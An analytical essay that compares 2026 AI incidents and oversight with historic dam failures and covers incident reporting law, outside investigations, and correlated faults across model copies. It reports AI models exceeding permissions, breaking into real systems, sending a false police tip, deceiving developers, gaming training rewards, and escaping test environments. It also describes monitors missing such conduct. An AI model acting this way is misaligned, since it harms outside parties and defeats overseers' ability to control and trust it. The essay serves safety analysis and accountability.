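Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described less serious cases. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal.

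In July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, Fortune reported in October. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable". The harm was small, but the delay shows that a developer can take weeks to find out that its model has acted on an outside system.

Disclosing failures has worked better than trying to detect them. OpenAI's account prompted a competitor to run a search, and a case nobody had suspected then turned up while files were being prepared for an outside investigator. At the Bureau of Reclamation, by contrast, designers never learned what had happened at Fontenelle, one of the Bureau's own dams.

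### What the law requires

Companies have made most of these disclosures voluntarily. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours.

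The law's definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths and injuries that result from losing control of a model or from someone stealing or tampering with it. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Anthropic reported no injuries from the four break-ins and says Claude never tried to conceal them, so they probably fell outside the definition. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer that gets more ability from less computation could fall below that threshold.

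The European Union's AI Act imposes a broader duty. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that do not. Serious incidents include severe harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The break-ins might qualify as such breaches, but a false tip that ends up as spam probably would not.

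Neither law requires the authorities to publish individual reports. California plans to publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. Regulators may therefore learn of a fault that other developers never hear about, as the Bureau's leaders did when they received Lane's memorandum on Fontenelle. The California law may also change. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a draft federal bill from Anthropic, leaked in October, would override significant parts of state law.

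### What outside investigators could see

Outside review of AI companies has expanded quickly. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the danger from AI agents they use internally, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In July, METR set out the questions that an outside investigation of an AI incident should answer and the access it might need. Anthropic later signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four break-ins for at least eight weeks. Anthropic allowed its employees to share confidential information with METR and provided transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

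The October review had a narrower basis. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their text but did neither. Examples that appeared in the internal version but not the public one led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring and could not have known it.

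The terms then improved. Akinai (2026) reports in the Japanese newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun that from 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff office space, company computers and nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that Anthropic had no veto over the risk analysis they published. But when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published its main conclusions freely and listed what it could not discuss.

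Anthropic explained that the redacted evidence could help other AI developers move faster. Dam engineers never had this problem, because nobody could use the Teton report to build a more dangerous dam. The reason may be sound, but the redactions leave readers dependent on METR's judgment, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A critic of METR has far less evidence than Rogers had on St. Francis. However, Anthropic published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 break-in, so outsiders can check that part of its analysis.

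An investigator also needs someone to act on the findings. On 5 November METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall pace, not on observations of current models. METR's review may have influenced the decision, though the timing does not prove it. METR cannot stop a release, whereas California could cancel the permit for the dam at the Forks.

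### Replaying a failure

At Teton the flood carried away the part of the dam that failed first, so investigators could not examine it. People investigating an AI failure can restart the model from any point in a recorded run, change the information it receives and compare the results. When Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, clearer signs that the target was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped on its own in the original run but kept attacking in most of the reruns, so luck may explain its better behaviour.

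These experiments overturned Anthropic's first explanation. In July the company had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly described the internet as simulated. In September it withdrew that claim and faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and for being too willing to cause harm to finish a task. The correction took six weeks, far less than the decades for which engineers repeated the hasty first account of the St. Francis failure.

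Anthropic found no single root cause of the faults in how it trained Mythos 5, but it suspects training tasks that a model can complete only by cheating, or that reward cheating by mistake. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, and it misbehaved more than Anthropic's ordinary models did. This is good evidence that flawed tasks can produce such behaviour, but weaker evidence that they did so in Mythos 5.

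The transcripts are also harder to interpret than a broken abutment, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its actions. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it no outside observer would see the answer.

### Stopping a model before release

Before Teton, the Bureau of Reclamation had never stopped a dam after construction of the dam itself had begun. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped a model about two months after the break-ins became public. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because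 it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help.

The decision shows that a company can give up a valuable product after testing reveals a serious fault. It was also cheaper than abandoning a half-built dam, since an AI developer can reuse much of its work. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

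Developers can also intervene during training. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for repair. But some human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from the automatic monitors as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

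All of these corrections depended on somebody noticing the fault. Anthropic says its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's, partly because it had never run an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It has since added one. In a simulated version of the incident, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5.

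A company that cancels a model's release still has the model, and it could do damage there if staff continue to use it for research. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as for users.

### One fault in many copies

Each dam has its own site, so a weakness at one does not usually cause others to fail at the same time. Suppose that 100 dams each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, so that one fails per year on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same year is less than one in ten million. If all 100 dams instead share a fault, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that something exposes it everywhere at once, the average is still one failure a year, but the chance of losing all of them in the same year is 1 percent.

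Copies of an AI model resemble the second case because they have the same weights, the numbers learned in training. In the Opus 4.7 incident, four separate runs attacked the same real company. Copies don't always behave identically, because their circumstances differ and their output is somewhat random. At AISI, Mythos 5 exceeded its instructions in 21 percent of runs. At that rate, there is about a 90 percent chance that at least one of ten runs will do so.

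Having many copies of a model therefore helps developers find common faults, as large fleets help aircraft investigators. Rare faults are harder to catch. If a model does something harmful once in every 100,000 uses, 10,000 test runs have only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it. If people then use the model ten million times a day, about 100 cases will occur on the first day. Developers can learn from these cases if the damage is small, but if a single case could do terminal harm, the first day would be a critical try.

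Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have matched 33 percent of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These were exam questions, so the result does not show that the models would also misbehave in similar ways. But OpenAI and Anthropic both found models that exceeded their permissions in 2026. Anthropic's experiment with flawed training tasks suggests one way a common training method could produce a common fault.

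Shared errors also weaken monitoring, because developers use AI models to monitor other AI models. One of Anthropic's new monitors checks a model's reasoning for sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of single steps, without the preceding history, they identified the system as real much more often. Giving a monitor less of the context that misled the first model may therefore partly solve the problem by making the monitor more independent.

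Software is much easier to repair than a dam. After Teton, the Bureau spent years correcting the filters and foundations of its older dams one at a time. Anthropic built a classifier to detect and block attempts to escape a test environment, and put it into use within about a month of its July report. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct or withdraw every copy there, but a bad update would reach those copies just as quickly. The company cannot correct or withdraw models whose weights other people have already downloaded. The 30 percent figure for the newer models suggests that the barriers around the models have so far improved faster than the models themselves.

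### Would people act on a warning shot?

A warning shot is a limited AI failure that reveals a danger before a terminal failure occurs. The 2026 incidents may qualify, since models harmed real targets against their developers' wishes but did little damage. In response, Anthropic paused tests, tightened its controls and asked for a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of AI development across the industry. Some of its leaders signed a public letter in support. AISI stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

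The case for optimism is that people can act before anyone dies, and that small failures prepare them for larger ones. Swiss engineers, for example, emptied the lake at Zeuzier because the dam had moved a few centimetres. It also helps to have a remedy ready, as supporters of registering California's engineers did when the St. Francis dam failed.

Some people who want to halt the development of superintelligence think an effective warning shot is unlikely. It would have to come early enough and be sudden and surprising enough to change minds. The public would also have to blame AI and want less of it as a result. Many plausible disasters would not meet all of these conditions. If AI helped someone start a pandemic, investigators might never prove it, just as they have not settled the origin of COVID-19. A cyberattack on a power grid might lead governments to buy more AI for defence. People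 might get used to a series of incidents, each slightly worse than the last.

The response to the break-ins gives the pessimists some support. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from that claim. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The letter was partly right, because the break-ins would probably not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But when an incident has two causes, people are tempted to fix the easier one and leave the other. Bellport similarly blamed the abutment at Fontenelle and left the Bureau's design alone.

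The AISI case is harder to dismiss than the four break-ins because the testers had opened the internet connection deliberately. It is more direct evidence of the model's behaviour and is probably the better warning.

Even people who recognise a warning may do too little. The landslide at Pontesei alerted Carlo Semenza to the danger at Vajont, but the operators later relied on a model test of slides that were too small. The Bureau had almost eleven years between Fontenelle and Teton to change its designs. AI developers release new models every few months, so they have much less time to find out whether they have learned the right lesson.
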